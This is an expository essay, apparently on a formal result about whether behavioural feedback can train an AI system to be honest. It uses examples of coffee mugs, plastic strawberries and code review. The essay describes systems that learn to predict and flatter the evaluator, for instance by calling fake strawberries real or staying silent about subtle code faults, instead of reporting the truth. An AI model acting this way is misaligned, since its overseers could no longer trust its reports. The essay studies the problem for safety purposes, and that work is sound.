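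A *causal influence diagram* can represent the problem. Circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for a system's decisions and diamonds for the score it receives. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a square shows what information the system has when it decides. Suppose a robot lifts a mug and the user asks whether there is coffee in it, but the evaluator has only a photograph taken from the side. The coffee affects the weight the robot measures. The photograph affects the evaluator's verdict, and the verdict affects the score. No arrow runs directly from the coffee to the score, because the evaluator can't reward an answer for matching something she can't see.

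The first result is a lemma about training in general. Let U be the score that the developers use and Ũ some other goal. Training is *ambiguous* between them if, in every training situation, exactly the same behaviour is best for both. The proof then takes a few steps:

1. Take an agent that behaves in the best possible way for Ũ in every situation, inside training and outside it.
2. Because training is ambiguous, this agent also gets the best possible score on U throughout training.
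3. A training method that may produce any agent with the best possible training score may therefore produce this one.
4. If there are new situations in which doing what is best for Ũ is very bad for U, the agent will do badly there while remaining fully capable.

The last step is goal misgeneralization. The yellow-mug robot is an example, where U is "bring a mug" and Ũ is "bring a yellow thing".

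In the main theorem, U rewards the answer that is most probably true and Ũ rewards agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator is never wrong in training, the two reward the same answers there, but they reward different answers in any case outside training where she would be wrong. So feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee that training produces the honest system, unless something else about the training favours honesty. Friedl and colleagues describe a system trained to say whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels all the training examples accurately, but some programs outside training contain faults too subtle for any engineer to find. The labels don't determine whether the system will report those faults or say what the engineer would have said.

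If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible in training simulates the evaluator. This formalizes Yudkowsky's point about labelling errors and also shows which errors matter. An error is *learnable* if the system's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the system recognizes plastic strawberries but can't tell which ones will fool the evaluator. If 30% of them do, its best guess is still that she will say a plastic strawberry isn't real, so the honest answer also earns the most reward. If 60% do, the system earns more by calling plastic strawberries real.

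This second theorem also assumes that the system's answer affects nothing except its score. This assumption fits a system that answers questions, but not one that can move the gripper in front of the camera. The lemma doesn't need it, so the lemma applies to robots as well. All the results about honesty assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers to exactly one of them. The theorem therefore assumes that somebody has already settled what the red box refers to.

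The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the premises. If training can't distinguish two systems and may produce either, it may produce the wrong one. This is underdetermination applied to an AI's goals. The important premise is that the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that do equally well, and real training often does. When Scimeca and colleagues made several features fit the training images equally well, their networks nearly always used colour. If networks had an equally strong tendency to answer honestly, developers could rely on it without contradicting the theorem.

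The theorem also doesn't cover probability. A method that produced an honest system in 999 out of 1,000 training runs would still not produce one with certainty. That rate would be good enough for a robot that fetches mugs, but less reassuring for a system whose single failure could do great harm. Nobody can measure the rate by behaviour alone when the evaluator can't tell which answer is true.

The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback. Some of what a network encodes is easy to find. Sakib and colleagues could read an object's position from their planner's internal code, though the planner mostly ignored it when choosing movements. Finding out what a system would report is harder. Gerigk and colleagues' action margin compares a robot's internal code with the codes for two named alternatives, and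 a similar test might compare "what is in the mug" with "what the evaluator thinks is in the mug". To check that test, developers would need cases in which the two differ and they know the truth. They could create a few by hiding information from an evaluator, but they would still have to assume that the system behaves the same way when nobody knows the answer.
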